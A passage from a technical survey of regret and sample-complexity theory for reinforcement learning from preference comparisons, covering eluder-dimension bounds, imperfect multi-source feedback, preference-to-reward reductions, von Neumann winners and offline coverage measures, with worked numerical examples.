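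The preference term comes from counting the rounds in which the learner is still very uncertain. Let the width of a round be the most that any two functions the learner has not ruled out differ on the pair of trajectories played. Regret in a round is at most a constant times this width plus the transition bonuses.

Any two remaining functions are each within β of the fit, so their squared differences over all past pairs add up to at most 4β. Suppose they differ by more than w at the current pair. If this pair is w-dependent on a group of earlier pairs, the squared differences over that group add up to more than w². The current pair can therefore be w-dependent on at most 4β/w² disjoint groups.

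The proof therefore sorts the rounds with width above w into slightly more than 4β/w² groups. It can always put a new round into a group of which it is independent. *Second Order Bounds for Contextual Bandits with Function Approximation* (2024) uses the same packing argument. Each group is then an independent sequence, so it contains at most d rounds, where d is the eluder dimension. The number of rounds with width above w is at most about

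d(4β/w² + 1).

With the widths sorted from largest to smallest, the t-th is therefore at most about 2√(dβ/t) once t is much larger than d. Adding these bounds over K rounds gives about 4√(dβK), plus at most d for the earliest terms. Since β is of order log N, total regret is at most of order √(dK log N). The eluder dimension d limits how often an input can be surprising, and log N determines how much data the learner needs before it can safely discard a wrong function.

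### What the bound gives for particular classes

The same algorithm works with success-or-failure labels after small changes. Chen, Zhong and colleagues prove a bound of the same form, in which a class of success probabilities for single trajectories replaces the preference class. The next table shows this bound for the ten-step chain, without constants and logarithms of K. Only the term for labels remains, because the chain's transitions are known.

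| Possible success probabilities | Log of covering number | Eluder dimension | Multiple of √K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for one secret trajectory, 0 for the rest | 6.9 | 1,023 | 84 |
| 0 or 1 according to a parity rule | 6.9 | 10 | 8.3 |
| A sum over steps | About 11 | About 11 | 11 |
| Any value for each trajectory | About 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 |

The general bound improves on the 32√K of an ordinary bandit algorithm for parity rules and sums, but not for the other two classes.

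For a link function applied to a linear score, the eluder dimension is of order dr², where r is the ratio of the link's largest slope to its smallest. The logarithm of the covering number is about d, so the term becomes dr√K. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives a bound of the same form for bandits. With the logistic link, r is a quarter of the curvature constant κ, so the term matches the κd√K of Dueling RL up to a constant factor. The ratio r is about 1.3 if scores can differ by at most 1, and about 5,500 if they can differ by 10.

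For success-or-failure labels with 11 features and scores between −5 and 5, the term is about 410√K. The corresponding term in Chatterji and colleagues' bound is about 55,000√K for the same problem. However, their bound grows more slowly with κ and becomes the smaller of the two when scores can exceed about 15.

Many classes that people use in practice have very large eluder dimensions. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* notes that the dimension is exponential even for a single ReLU neuron, a unit whose output is zero until a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. With a high threshold, the output is zero except for inputs close to one direction, much like a reward that is zero except on one secret trajectory. So although the theorem covers neural-network scores in principle, its bound may be too large to be useful.

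Chen, Zhong and colleagues also prove a lower bound for linear classes. A learner that has only success-or-failure labels can create a comparison by playing two trajectories and declaring the successful one the winner, tossing a coin if their labels are equal. Any algorithm for comparisons can therefore solve problems with labels, so lower bounds for labels also apply to comparisons. With p features for preferences and q for transitions, worst-case regret is at least of order (p + q)√K, while the upper bound is of order p√K + q√(HK). They conjecture that better analysis could remove the extra √H from the upper bound. The lower bound does not show that √(d log N) is necessary for every nonlinear class.

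The analysis also covers rounds in which the learner plays n trajectories and people compare every pair. For a fixed number of episodes, increasing n from two to four reduces the preference term by a factor of √2 but triples the number of comparisons. The transition term doesn't change, because extra comparisons of the same trajectories add no information about the environment.

### Classes on trajectories instead of state-action pairs

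*Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* (Osband and Van Roy, 2014) uses the same kind of confidence set for ordinary reinforcement learning. In that setting, each reward depends on a single state-action pair, so observing it gives information about every trajectory that includes that pair. The ten-step chain has only 20 step-action combinations, so any class of per-step rewards on it has an eluder dimension of at most 20.

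A class defined on trajectories can include rewards that no sum over steps can express, such as parity rules or the coffee robot's reward. But the limit on the eluder dimension then rises from 2H to 2^H, or from 20 to 1,024 when H = 10. The guarantee is then useful only if the class has enough structure for a few trajectories to determine the scores of the rest. An additive reward doesn't always provide this structure, since some simple classes of per-step rewards take exponentially many episodes to learn from outcomes alone.

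As with linear trajectory scores, the learner can't plan backwards from the last step. Wang and colleagues note that the algorithm of Chen, Zhong and colleagues is computationally inefficient even with a small table of states.

Free choice of both trajectories can increase the eluder dimension further. With two steps, the parity class has an eluder dimension of 2 on single trajectories. Over pairs, however, there is an independent sequence of three comparisons, namely 00 with 01, then 10 with 11, then 00 with 10:

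- After the first comparison, the subset {2} and the subset {1, 2} still agree, since both make 01 the better trajectory. They disagree on the second comparison.
- The empty subset and the subset {1} agree on the first two comparisons, which are ties under both. They disagree on the third.

If the learner always compares new trajectories with 00, which has reward 0 under every parity rule, each comparison depends on only one unknown reward and the dimension is 2 again.

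### Several sources with imperfect preferences

The results so far assume that each verdict is drawn at random according to the true preference function. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) allows M sources of feedback, such as annotators or learned reward models, whose verdicts may be systematically wrong. In each of K episodes, the learner plays one policy and pairs its trajectory with one from a fixed reference policy. Each source gives a separate verdict on this pair. The true reward may depend on the whole history.

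Let p_k be the ideal probability that the learner's trajectory wins in episode k, and let p_k^m be the probability under source m. Shi and colleagues require

Σ |p_k^m − p_k| ≤ ω

for every source, where the sum runs over all K episodes. A source that is off by 0.2 in 100 episodes and correct otherwise uses a budget of 20. A source that is off by 0.05 in every episode uses 500 over 10,000 episodes, and its total keeps growing with K. Persistent biases of this kind can therefore make the guarantee grow linearly.

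Regret is measured in the probability of beating the reference policy, so an episode costs at most 1. For general classes, the upper bound is of order

√(d_pref K log N_pref / M) + ω(d_pref + d_trans) + √(d_trans H K log N_trans) + HKε,

up to logarithmic factors. The two complexity measures now refer to differences between functions in each class. The last term arises because the algorithm keeps only a weighted sample of past data, which approximates the full data to accuracy ε. For regret to grow as √K, ε must shrink at least as fast as 1/√K.

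Shi and colleagues summarise this result as √(K/M) + ω, but that rate applies only when the learner knows the transitions. Otherwise, the transition term still grows as √K however many sources there are, because all M sources compare the same two trajectories.

With known transitions, more sources help until √(K/M) falls to about ω. Suppose K = 10,000 and ω = 20, and ignore the complexity of the class. The bound is 100 + 20 = 120 with one source and 20 + 20 = 40 with 25 sources. Going from 25 sources to 100 lowers it only to 30. The bound covers the worst case, in which every source errs in the same direction. If their errors partly cancel, more sources could help more than this.

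The lower bound is of order max{√(K/M), ω}, capped at K. Two small problems explain its parts:

- One of d actions beats the reference slightly more than half the time, and the others beat it exactly half the time. With M accurate verdicts per episode, finding the better action costs regret of order √(dK/M).
- One of two actions is better by ω/K, but every source answers at random with equal odds. The total deviation is at most ω, and the verdicts don't reveal which action is better. A learner picks the wrong one half the time on average, which costs ω/2.

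Some regret proportional to ω is therefore unavoidable, but the lower bound does not show that the upper bound's extra factor of d_pref + d_trans is necessary.

Regret can be much higher if an algorithm ignores the errors. Shi and colleagues consider a standard optimistic algorithm that averages all the verdicts and treats the result as unbiased. Drawing on earlier work on linear bandits, they argue that its regret can be of order ω√K, or 2,000 in the example. A few wrong verdicts about a rarely tried kind of trajectory can distort the estimate, and the algorithm's margin of error doesn't allow for this.

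Their own algorithm gives less weight to comparisons it was very uncertain about when it made them. This limits how far each wrong verdict can move the estimate, so the errors add up to a multiple of ω. The algorithm also widens the confidence set to allow for the remaining bias. This requires an upper limit on ω in advance, and the guarantee can fail if ω exceeds that limit. With known transitions and a linear score, setting the limit to √(K/M) leaves the order of the bound unchanged and protects against any smaller ω.

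## Turning comparisons into rewards for a standard algorithm

Each of the algorithms for comparisons so far has its own exploration rule and proof. Wang and colleagues instead reuse an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm by placing a program called the preference-to-reward interface between it and the people who give feedback. The interface uses people's comparisons to work out the rewards the algorithm needs. Wang and colleagues conclude that learning from preferences may be no harder than learning from rewards. Their results support this well when people compare single actions, but much less when people compare whole trajectories.

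### How the interface produces a reward

The interface needs a known link function and a class of candidate reward functions that contains the true one. Before learning starts, it plays a random policy once and keeps the resulting trajectory, τ₀, as a fixed reference. When the algorithm requests the reward of a trajectory τ, the interface proceeds as follows:

1. If it has already supplied a reward for τ, it returns the same number again.
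2. Otherwise, it computes r(τ) − r(τ₀) for every candidate r that still fits past comparisons. If all the results lie within 2ε₀ of each other, where ε₀ is a set tolerance, it returns one of them and asks nobody.
3. If they differ by more, it has people compare τ with τ₀ m times. It converts the share of wins into a difference in score by inverting the link function. Under the Bradley–Terry model, for example, a share of 73% becomes a lead of 1.
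4. It stores this result and discards every candidate whose squared errors on the stored results add up to more than ε₀²/4.

All rewards are relative to τ₀, which doesn't affect which policy is best.

In the three-step chain with an additive reward, let τ₀ be 000. If the algorithm first tries 110, 101 and 011, the interface needs comparisons for all three. Suppose it finds that they lead τ₀ by 0.5, 0.7 and 0.4. These leads determine the score of every other trajectory. For example, the lead of 111 is half their sum, or 0.8. Even if the algorithm plays thousands more episodes, people don't need to make any more comparisons.

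Wang and colleagues consider two simpler designs. In the first, people judge every episode, so their workload grows with the number of episodes and training has to stop each time for an answer. In the second, the learner works out the whole reward function before training, so it first needs data on everything that might matter. Collecting that data is an exploration problem at least as hard as reinforcement learning.

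### How accurate the rewards must be

The interface's rewards are slightly wrong, so the algorithm must tolerate errors. Suppose an algorithm normally finds a policy within ε of the best after C(ε, δ) episodes, with probability at least 1 − δ. It is g(ε)-robust if it still does so when the reward of each trajectory is off by up to g(ε).

With a small table of states and a separate reward for each state-action pair, an error of up to ε/(4H) in the reward at each step is acceptable. Over H steps, it changes a policy's value by at most ε/4 and the gap between two policies by at most ε/2. A policy within ε/2 of the best for the estimated rewards is therefore within ε of the best for the true rewards.

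The main theorem combines a robust algorithm with the interface. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the learner finds a policy within ε of the best using

C(ε, δ) episodes and about d²/(α² g(ε)²) comparisons,

up to logarithmic factors. Here α is the link function's smallest slope over the possible score differences, so 1/α is the curvature constant. The number d is the eluder dimension of the reward class after adding a free constant to each function.

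The interface needs comparisons only when candidates that fit all the earlier results still disagree. This can happen for at most d trajectories, which gives one factor of d. The other factor arises because errors in the d stored results accumulate, so each result must be accurate to about g(ε)/√d. An error of x in the share of wins can become an error of x/α in the score, so this accuracy takes about d/(α² g(ε)²) comparisons per trajectory.

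The free constant adds only about 1 to the dimension of a linear class. For a general class with dimension d′, Wang and colleagues can only bound the new dimension by a multiple of H d′^1.5/ε₀, so the number of comparisons could be much larger.

They also show how to make any algorithm slightly robust to errors in the rewards, by replacing each reward with a random choice between 2H and −2H that has the same average. If the rewards are off by at most 1/C, where C is the number of episodes, the probabilities of these choices barely change, and the chance of failure at most triples. However, g(ε) is only 1/C, so the number of comparisons grows as C². It is independent of C only for algorithms that tolerate larger errors.

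The m verdicts on each pair must be independent. Wang and colleagues extend the interface to rankings of K trajectories. In theory, a ranking that contains many copies of the same two trajectories provides K/2 independent comparisons, which reduces the number of queries by up to a factor of about K. But they doubt that one person would rank identical copies independently, and the same doubt applies to asking one person to compare the same pair m times.

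### When people compare single actions

The clearest support for the claim that preferences are no harder than rewards comes from small tables of states. The interface treats a single state-action pair as if it were a trajectory, and people compare the immediate rewards of two such pairs. With UCBVI-BF, a standard algorithm for per-step rewards, the learner needs about

H³SA/ε² episodes and H²S²A²/(α²ε²) comparisons,

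with each step's reward in [0, 1]. The number of episodes is of the same order as for UCBVI-BF with observed rewards, and the computation is efficient.

Two immediate rewards differ by at most 1, so 1/α² is about 26 under the Bradley–Terry model. With H = 10, S = 100, A = 4 and ε = 1, which is a tenth of the range of returns, the bounds are about 400,000 episodes and 420 million comparisons. Most of these comparisons seem unnecessary. In a table, each of the 400 state–action pairs has its own reward, so an error in one entry doesn't affect the others. The first time the algorithm visits a pair, the interface could compare that pair directly with the reference, to an accuracy of ε/(4H). This would take about SAH²/(α²ε²) comparisons, or one million here.

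In this result, people effectively provide per-step feedback. They must judge the immediate reward of one action, without considering where it leads, and may have to compare actions from unrelated states. The result shows that replacing per-step scores with per-step comparisons requires few or no extra episodes. It doesn't address how many extra episodes are needed when people judge only whole episodes. *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (2025), which studies comparisons between two actions in the same state, likewise notes that such comparisons can't be directly reduced to comparisons of trajectories, or vice versa.

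### When people compare whole trajectories

If people compare whole trajectories, the interface returns one number per trajectory. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm must then be able to learn from a single number per episode. UCBVI-BF can't, because it needs a reward at every step. The interface turns comparisons into numbers, but the algorithm must still handle sparse feedback and any dependence on history.

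An algorithm for noisy totals, such as the one by Efroni and colleagues, receives the right kind of label. But the robustness argument for tables doesn't cover it, because the interface may use a different candidate for each trajectory. The interface's errors then need not be a sum over steps, even if the true reward is.

Wang and colleagues instead use optimistic maximum likelihood estimation (OMLE), which can handle rewards and policies that depend on the whole history. The algorithm keeps every transition model whose likelihood is close to the highest and every reward function that agrees with the labels to within the allowed error. In each round, it finds the policy, transition model and reward function that together predict the highest value, then plays that policy. If one policy per round is enough for exploration, the learner needs about

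H² d_P log|P|/ε² + H d_R/ε episodes and d_R d²/(α²ε²) comparisons,

where trajectory rewards lie in [0, H]. The number d_P measures the complexity of the transition class P, and d_R is the eluder dimension of the reward class without the free constant.

Allowing the reward to depend on history increases d_R. In the ten-step chain, d_R is about 11 if the reward is a sum over steps and 1,024 if it can be any function of the trajectory, which makes the second term of the episode bound 93 times as large. That term grows only as 1/ε because the interface averages out the noise in people's verdicts before passing labels to the algorithm. The number of comparisons still grows as 1/ε².

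Wang and colleagues suspect that treating the algorithm as a black box wastes comparisons, so they also modify OMLE directly. The modified version, P-OMLE, has no interface. It keeps the reward functions that give past verdicts a high likelihood, and in each round picks the policy and model with the highest predicted lead over τ₀. It then requests a single comparison between the new trajectory and τ₀. The guarantee for both episodes and comparisons is of order

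H² d_P log|P|/ε² + H² d log|R|/(α²ε²),

where |R| is the number of candidate reward functions. For linear scores, a fine grid of weights makes log|R| about d, up to logarithmic factors.

The next table shows the reward terms for the ten-step chain, as multiples of 1/(α²ε²). Its last column leaves out the factor H² in P-OMLE's reward term, which seems avoidable. The factor comes from combining two errors, of order √(dT log|R|)/α and H√T after T rounds, into a single product. A link function can rise by at most 1 over a range of 2H, so α is at most 1/(2H), which makes the second error no larger than the first.

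| What the score may depend on | d | Interface with OMLE | P-OMLE, as stated | P-OMLE without H² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each step separately | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Steps and pairs of steps | 55 | 170,000 | 300,000 | 3,000 |
| Anything in the trajectory | 1,023 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 1.0 × 10⁸ | 1.0 × 10⁶ |

As stated, P-OMLE's bound is smaller only when d is larger than H². P-OMLE also requires comparisons the whole time it is learning the transitions, whereas the interface does not.

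All these figures still need multiplying by 1/α². With the logistic link and scores between 0 and 10, this factor is about 5 × 10⁸, compared with 26 for single actions. The fixed reference τ₀ makes this worse because it comes from a random policy. As the learner improves, its trajectories may score so far above τ₀ that the comparisons fall on the flat part of the link function. Wang and colleagues conjecture that a local measure of the slope could replace α and reduce this exponential dependence on H.

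Large differences in score are common in practice. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* notes that one language-model response is often overwhelmingly preferred to another. According to *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), later work on language models avoids the exponential factor by optimising preference regret instead of reward regret.

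Another way to reuse standard algorithms is to call one as a subroutine. The algorithm in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) explores by randomisation and assumes access to a solver for ordinary reinforcement learning problems. This avoids the difficult joint search of optimistic methods such as OMLE. One version collects trajectory pairs in batches and selects the most informative ones, so people can compare them in parallel. In experiments, it was competitive with learning from rewards while using few comparisons.

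### Why fitting a reward first can fail forever

A simpler approach is to fit one reward function to past feedback, use it to fill in the per-step rewards, and pass these to a standard algorithm. Chen, Jia and colleagues give an example in which this approach never finds the best policy. In their example, the feedback is the total reward of each episode, without noise, instead of a comparison. Each episode has two steps, and each step has one state and two actions, a₁ and a₂. The learner considers only the two reward functions in this table.

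| Reward function | Step 1, either action | Step 2, a₁ | Step 2, a₂ | Total with a₁ at step 2 | Total with a₂ at step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| False | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

The best choice at step 2 is a₁. But if the learner takes a₂, it sees a total of 0.39, which both functions predict exactly. Suppose the fit then selects the false function. The learner gives the standard algorithm rewards of 0 and 0.39 for the two steps.

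In the example, the standard algorithm is GOLF, which follows the most optimistic value function that fits its data. It chooses among four candidates. Before it has any data, the highest prediction, 0.59, comes from a candidate that favours a₂, so GOLF takes a₂. The filled-in rewards never change this choice, because the two candidates that favour a₁ fit them no better and predict lower values. (The proof misstates the error of one of these two candidates, but the correct figure gives a tie and the conclusion still holds.) Each new fit ends in the same tie, so GOLF keeps taking a₂ and the learner loses 0.01 in every episode.

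More data can't help, because every episode with a₂ fits both functions equally well. Adding noise to the totals wouldn't help either, since both functions predict the same average. The proof assumes that the fit always breaks ties the wrong way, so this is a worst case.

The learner fails because it explores with a single reward function, ignoring its uncertainty about the reward. The joint method of Chen, Jia and colleagues considers both functions and, since they fit the data equally well, follows the more optimistic one. The true function predicts a total of 0.40 if the learner takes a₁, while the false one predicts at most 0.39, so the learner tries a₁. The resulting total of 0.40 rules out the false function.

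The interface avoids the failure because it returns only rewards that all the remaining candidates agree on. If people compare single actions, the reward for a₂ at step 2 minus the reward for an action at step 1 is −0.01 under the true function and 0.39 under the false one, so the interface requests comparisons and discards the false function. If people compare whole trajectories, the interface returns only the total reward for each trajectory, and OMLE keeps both functions until it has tried a₁.

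This protection depends on giving the algorithm rewards at the level people judged. If the interface learned totals from trajectory comparisons and then took the step rewards from any remaining candidate, it could repeat the mistake. Both candidates give a₂ the same total, so the interface might use the false function's step rewards of 0 and 0.39 without requesting a comparison.

### When comparisons cannot identify the best policy

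The interface also requires a known link function. Wang and colleagues show that without one, even knowing every comparison probability exactly may not be enough. Suppose an episode can end in A, B or C. People prefer A to B 70% of the time, B to C 80%, and A to C 90.3%. One action always leads to B. The other leads to A with probability 0.61 and to C with probability 0.39.

| Link function | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Average score of the gamble |
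|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.847 | 0 | −1.386 | −0.02 |
| Slope 1 up to a lead of 0.3, then about half as steep | 0.2 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.005 |

Both link functions fit all three probabilities, but the safe action is best under the logistic one and the gamble is best under the other. (Wang and colleagues print the probabilities of A and C the other way round, which makes the safe action best in both cases.)

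A known link function can also be too flat. If people always pick the better outcome, their answers give only the order of A, B and C, which isn't enough to settle the earlier choice between a certain B and an even chance of A or C. Scores of 0.5, 0 and −1 make the gamble worth −0.25, less than B, while scores of 1, 0 and −0.5 make it worth 0.25, more than B. Both problems arise only when the environment is random.

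### Preferences that fit no score

Some preferences don't fit any score, because a score always puts the options in order. Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which people's preferences were intransitive. Suppose people prefer trajectory A to B 90% of the time, B to C 70% of the time, and C to A 70% of the time. Each trajectory then loses to another more often than not.

A random choice can still avoid losing on average. A policy that produces C half the time, and A and B a quarter of the time each, wins half of its comparisons with each of the three. It is a von Neumann winner, which means no other policy beats it more than half the time. Chen, Zhong and colleagues measure regret against such a policy.

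If preferences come from a score and the environment is deterministic, the von Neumann winner is the policy with the highest score. In a random environment the two can differ, as in the earlier example of the policy that always earns 0.01. Wang and colleagues call a policy an ε-approximate winner if its duality gap is at most ε, which means no other policy beats it with probability above (1 + ε)/2.

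They find such a policy by treating the problem as a two-player game. Each player acts in its own copy of the environment and sees only its own trajectory. Player 1's payoff is the probability that people prefer its trajectory over player 2's, which player 2 tries to minimize. In a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by switching policies, both play von Neumann winners.

For preferences that depend on whole trajectories, they adapt OMLE to this game. In each round, the learner finds the most promising candidate for the winner and the strongest plausible opponent, plays both and requests a comparison. If one exploration policy per player is enough, the bound is of order

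(d_P log|P| + d_M log|M|)/ε²,

where M is the class of possible preference functions and d_M is its eluder dimension over pairs of trajectories. The slope α no longer appears, because the goal is a high probability of winning and the learner doesn't need to convert verdicts into scores. However, the range of scores can still matter through d_M, because the earlier bound on the eluder dimension for a logistic link grows with the curvature constant.

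The problem is easier when only final states matter, as when people judge a cleaning robot by how the kitchen looks at the end. Each player can then run a standard algorithm for adversarial rewards. Every step earns 0 except the last, which earns 1 for the player whose final state people prefer and 0 for the other. The rewards change between episodes because the opponent's policy changes, but they don't depend on earlier steps, so each player always has a Markov policy that is a best response.

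This takes about S²AH³/ε² episodes with a small table of states, and the same number of comparisons. For S = 100, A = 4, H = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is about 4 billion of each. A version for linear transitions needs about d⁷H¹⁴/ε⁷, where d is now the number of features, because its underlying algorithm has regret growing as K^(6/7).

The final policy is a random mixture of all the policies that player 1 used, so it is not Markov. When there are few states and actions, the learner can replace it with a Markov policy by playing the mixture for more episodes and recording how often it takes each action in each state at each step. A policy that copies these frequencies reaches each final state with nearly the same probability, so it wins nearly as often. Wang and colleagues state that this takes about SA/ε² extra episodes, although their proof appears to need H² times as many.

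## Learning from a fixed set of recorded comparisons

Every learner discussed so far can play new episodes. If two candidate rewards fit its data equally well, it can try a trajectory that they score differently. A learner that has only recorded episodes and comparisons can't do this, so what it can learn depends on how well the records cover what a good policy would do.

### Two measures of coverage

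Let μ be the policy that produced the records, and let π be the policy the learner wants to match, usually the best one. State-action coverage compares how often the two policies take each action in each state at each step:

C_sa = max over h, s, a of d_h^π(s, a) / d_h^μ(s, a).

Trajectory coverage makes the same comparison for whole trajectories:

C_traj = max over τ of P_π(τ) / P_μ(τ).

Both equal 1 if the records come from π itself, and a larger number means worse coverage.

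Suppose each action in the records for the ten-step chain was chosen at random from the two available, and π always takes action 1. At each step, action 1 has probability 1 under π and 1/2 in the records, so C_sa is 2. But π always produces the same trajectory, and each recorded trajectory matches it with probability 1/1,024, so C_traj is 1,024. With H steps, C_sa is still 2 and C_traj is 2^H.

In a random environment, the transition probabilities cancel in the ratio of trajectory probabilities, leaving a product of H ratios of action probabilities. Trajectory coverage is therefore good only if the recording policy was close to π. If the recording policy takes action 1 at each step 90% of the time, C_sa is 1.1 and C_traj is 2.9.

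### Choosing the policy with the best worst case

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study recorded comparisons when the reward can depend on the whole history. (Their 2024 paper on exploring first and asking afterwards lets the learner collect its own trajectories.) Their algorithm, FREEHAND, works as follows when the learner knows the transitions:

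1. It fits a reward function to the recorded verdicts by maximum likelihood.
2. It keeps every candidate reward whose log-likelihood is within a set threshold of the best fit.
3. For each policy, it finds the remaining candidate that gives the policy the smallest lead over a reference distribution of trajectories.
4. It returns the policy whose smallest lead is largest.

In the three-step chain, suppose the records contain thousands of comparisons between 000 and 100, only a few between 000 and 010, and none that use action 1 at step 3. Among the remaining candidates, b₁ might be 0.4, b₂ anywhere between −0.3 and 0.9, and b₃ anywhere between −1 and 1. The table gives the possible leads over 000, taking the middle of each range as the best fit.

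| Trajectory | Smallest lead | Best fit | Largest lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 110 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| 111 | −0.9 | 0.7 | 2.3 |

An optimistic learner would try 111 and correct its estimate if the result was disappointing. FREEHAND can't correct anything, so it chooses 100.

The method uses leads because comparisons don't determine the additive constant in the scores. If the reference is the distribution of the recorded trajectories, the returned policy is also, with high probability, at least as good as the policy that produced them. The recording policy's lead over itself is zero under every candidate, so the largest worst-case lead is at least zero.

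The number of recorded pairs that guarantees a policy within ε of π is of order

C_r² κ² log N / ε²,

where N is essentially the covering number of the reward class. Total rewards lie in [0, r_max], and κ is the curvature constant for differences up to r_max. To define C_r, let e_r(τ, τ′) be the error that candidate r makes in the difference in score between τ and τ′. Then C_r² is the largest value, over all candidates, of

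(average of e_r when τ comes from π and τ′ from the reference)² / (average of e_r² over recorded pairs).

With the recorded distribution as the reference, C_r² is at most C_traj for any reward class, and it can be much smaller for a narrow one. Suppose the reward in the H-step chain is additive, the records are uniformly random, and a candidate has errors e₁, …, e_H in its bonuses. The ratio in C_r² is then (Σe_h/2)² / (Σe_h²/2), which is at most H/2. For wider classes, the same calculation gives an upper bound of half the number of free weights.

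| What the score may depend on (H = 10) | Free weights | C_r² | Guarantee, as a multiple of κ²/ε² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each step separately | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Steps and pairs of steps | 55 | 27.5 | 1,500 |
| Anything in the trajectory | 1,023 | 511.5 | 520,000 |

The last column uses the number of weights for log N, up to logarithmic factors. A wider class increases the guarantee both because there are more weights to fit and because a candidate can be more wrong about π while still fitting the records.

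If the transitions are unknown, the learner also considers every plausible transition model and plans for the worst one. This adds a term that depends only on state-action coverage. The transitions are still Markov, so history-dependent rewards don't make them harder to learn.

FREEHAND's search over policies and rewards is computationally hard in general. Zhan and colleagues suggest replacing the threshold with a penalty for poor fit and improving the policy and reward by gradient steps.

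### Which rewards the lower bounds use

Zhan and colleagues argue that trajectory coverage is necessary. They give two lower bounds, which use different kinds of reward.

One lower-bound example uses a history-dependent reward. The trajectory that takes action 1 at every step has reward 1/2 + x or 1/2 − x, and every other trajectory has reward 1/2. For coverage C of at least 2, each recorded trajectory takes action 1 at every step with probability 1/C and action 0 at every step otherwise. A comparison helps determine the sign of x only if it pairs these two trajectories. When C = 1,024, this happens in about 1 in 512 pairs. The learner needs about 1/x² such comparisons, so when x is on the order of ε, finding a policy within ε of the best takes on the order of C/ε² recorded pairs. This nearly matches the dependence on C_traj and ε in the upper bound.

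However, action 1 appears with probability 1/C at each step of these records, so state-action coverage is C as well. The argument works even for one-step episodes, where every reward is additive. It proves that poor coverage increases the amount of data needed, but it doesn't separate the two coverage measures or show that history-dependent rewards require more data than additive ones.

The other lower bound does separate the measures, and it uses additive rewards. Only the last two steps matter. Reward A gives 1 each time action 1 is taken in those steps, and reward B gives 1 each time action 0 is taken.

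| Last two actions | In the records | Total under A | Total under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | No | 2 | 0 |
| 0, 0 | No | 0 | 2 |

All recorded trajectories have the same total under both rewards, so each comparison is equally likely to go either way. The best possible total is 2 under either reward, but any trajectory's totals under A and B add up to 2, so any policy falls short by at least 1 under one of them. If the two recorded endings are equally common, state-action coverage is only 2, but trajectory coverage is infinite because the best trajectory never appears in the data, and no number of comparisons helps.

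### When state-action coverage is enough

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. Their records contain the exact total reward of each trajectory. The reward is additive, and totals lie in [0, 1]. The learner fits per-step rewards to half of the records by least squares, fills in the missing rewards in the other half, and passes the result to any standard algorithm for recorded data. With n trajectories, the fitted reward misjudges the value of any policy π by at most about

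√(H³ C_sa log|R| / n),

where |R| is the number of candidate rewards.

In the earlier online example, the learner failed when it fitted a reward first, because it never tried action a₁. When a fixed set of records has good coverage, it already contains a₁. But the standard algorithm needs good coverage of every policy it might return, since the fitted reward may overvalue a policy that the records rarely show. A pessimistic version needs good coverage only of the best policy.

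The fit guarantees small errors in the totals of recorded trajectories, but the learner needs small errors on the trajectories that π produces. Moving directly from one distribution to the other costs a factor of C_traj. Jia and colleagues replace this factor with their change-of-trajectory-measure lemma. Let f(s, a) be the error in the fitted reward for one step, and let f(τ) be its sum over a trajectory. Then

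E_π[f(τ)²] ≤ c · H³ · C_sa · E_μ[f(τ)²]

for some constant c.

This is surprising because large errors at different steps could cancel in the recorded totals but not in those of π. The proof rules this out for Markov recording policies:

1. Consider a state s that the records visit often. Given s, the earlier and later parts of a recorded episode are independent. The errors in the two parts nearly always add up to almost zero, which is possible only if each is nearly constant. So there is a number e(s) such that the error before s is close to e(s) and the error from s onwards is close to −e(s).
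2. If an action takes the learner from s to s′, the error in its reward must be close to e(s′) − e(s). Otherwise, recorded trajectories that include this step would have large errors in their totals.
3. Along any trajectory made of such steps, these differences cancel in sequence. The total error is therefore small even if the trajectory never appears in the records.
4. Steps that break this pattern are rare in the records, and π takes them at most C_sa times as often.

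Allowing for a bad step at any of the H positions gives one factor of H. Small errors can also add up over H steps, and squaring their total gives two more factors of H.

The lemma is useful for how it scales with H, since the constant in its proof is large (7,425). In the ten-step chain with uniformly random records, the ratio of the two squared errors is at most 11, which is the number of free parameters in an additive reward.

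### Why the two results agree

The lemma needs a Markov recording policy and an additive reward. The second lower bound of Zhan and colleagues uses a recording policy that is not Markov. With one state per step, a Markov policy chooses each action independently of the previous ones. If it takes each action half the time, half of its trajectories end in 1, 1 or 0, 0, from which one can tell whether A or B is correct. In the records behind the lower bound, the second-to-last action determines the last one, so the errors before and after the last state can both be large and still cancel every time.

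Such records can easily arise in practice. Pooling episodes from two policies, one that always ends in 1, 0 and another that always ends in 0, 1, produces them even though each policy is Markov on its own. A state-action coverage of 2, calculated from the pooled frequencies, would then be misleading.

If the reward depends on history, the proof fails at its first step, even with Markov records. The error after state s may then depend on what happened before s, so there may be no single number e(s).

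For example, suppose a candidate reward is wrong by 1 on one secret trajectory of the chain and correct on all others. Its average squared error is 1/2^H on uniformly random records and 1 under a policy that always plays the secret trajectory. The ratio is 2^H, although C_sa is only 2. At H = 50, the ratio is about 10¹⁵, but the lemma would limit it to about 2 × 10⁹ even with its large constant. The learner also can't identify a secret trajectory that its records don't contain, and n random episodes include any given trajectory with probability at most n/2^H. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* proves an exponential lower bound for a related reward that requires every step to succeed.

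Adding the relevant history to the state makes the reward additive again, but the learner then needs data that covers the enlarged states well. If each state contains the whole history, state-action coverage equals trajectory coverage, so the lemma offers no advantage. Jia and colleagues note that this happens when a language model writes one token at a time and its state is all the text so far.

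### The price of one label when the reward is additive

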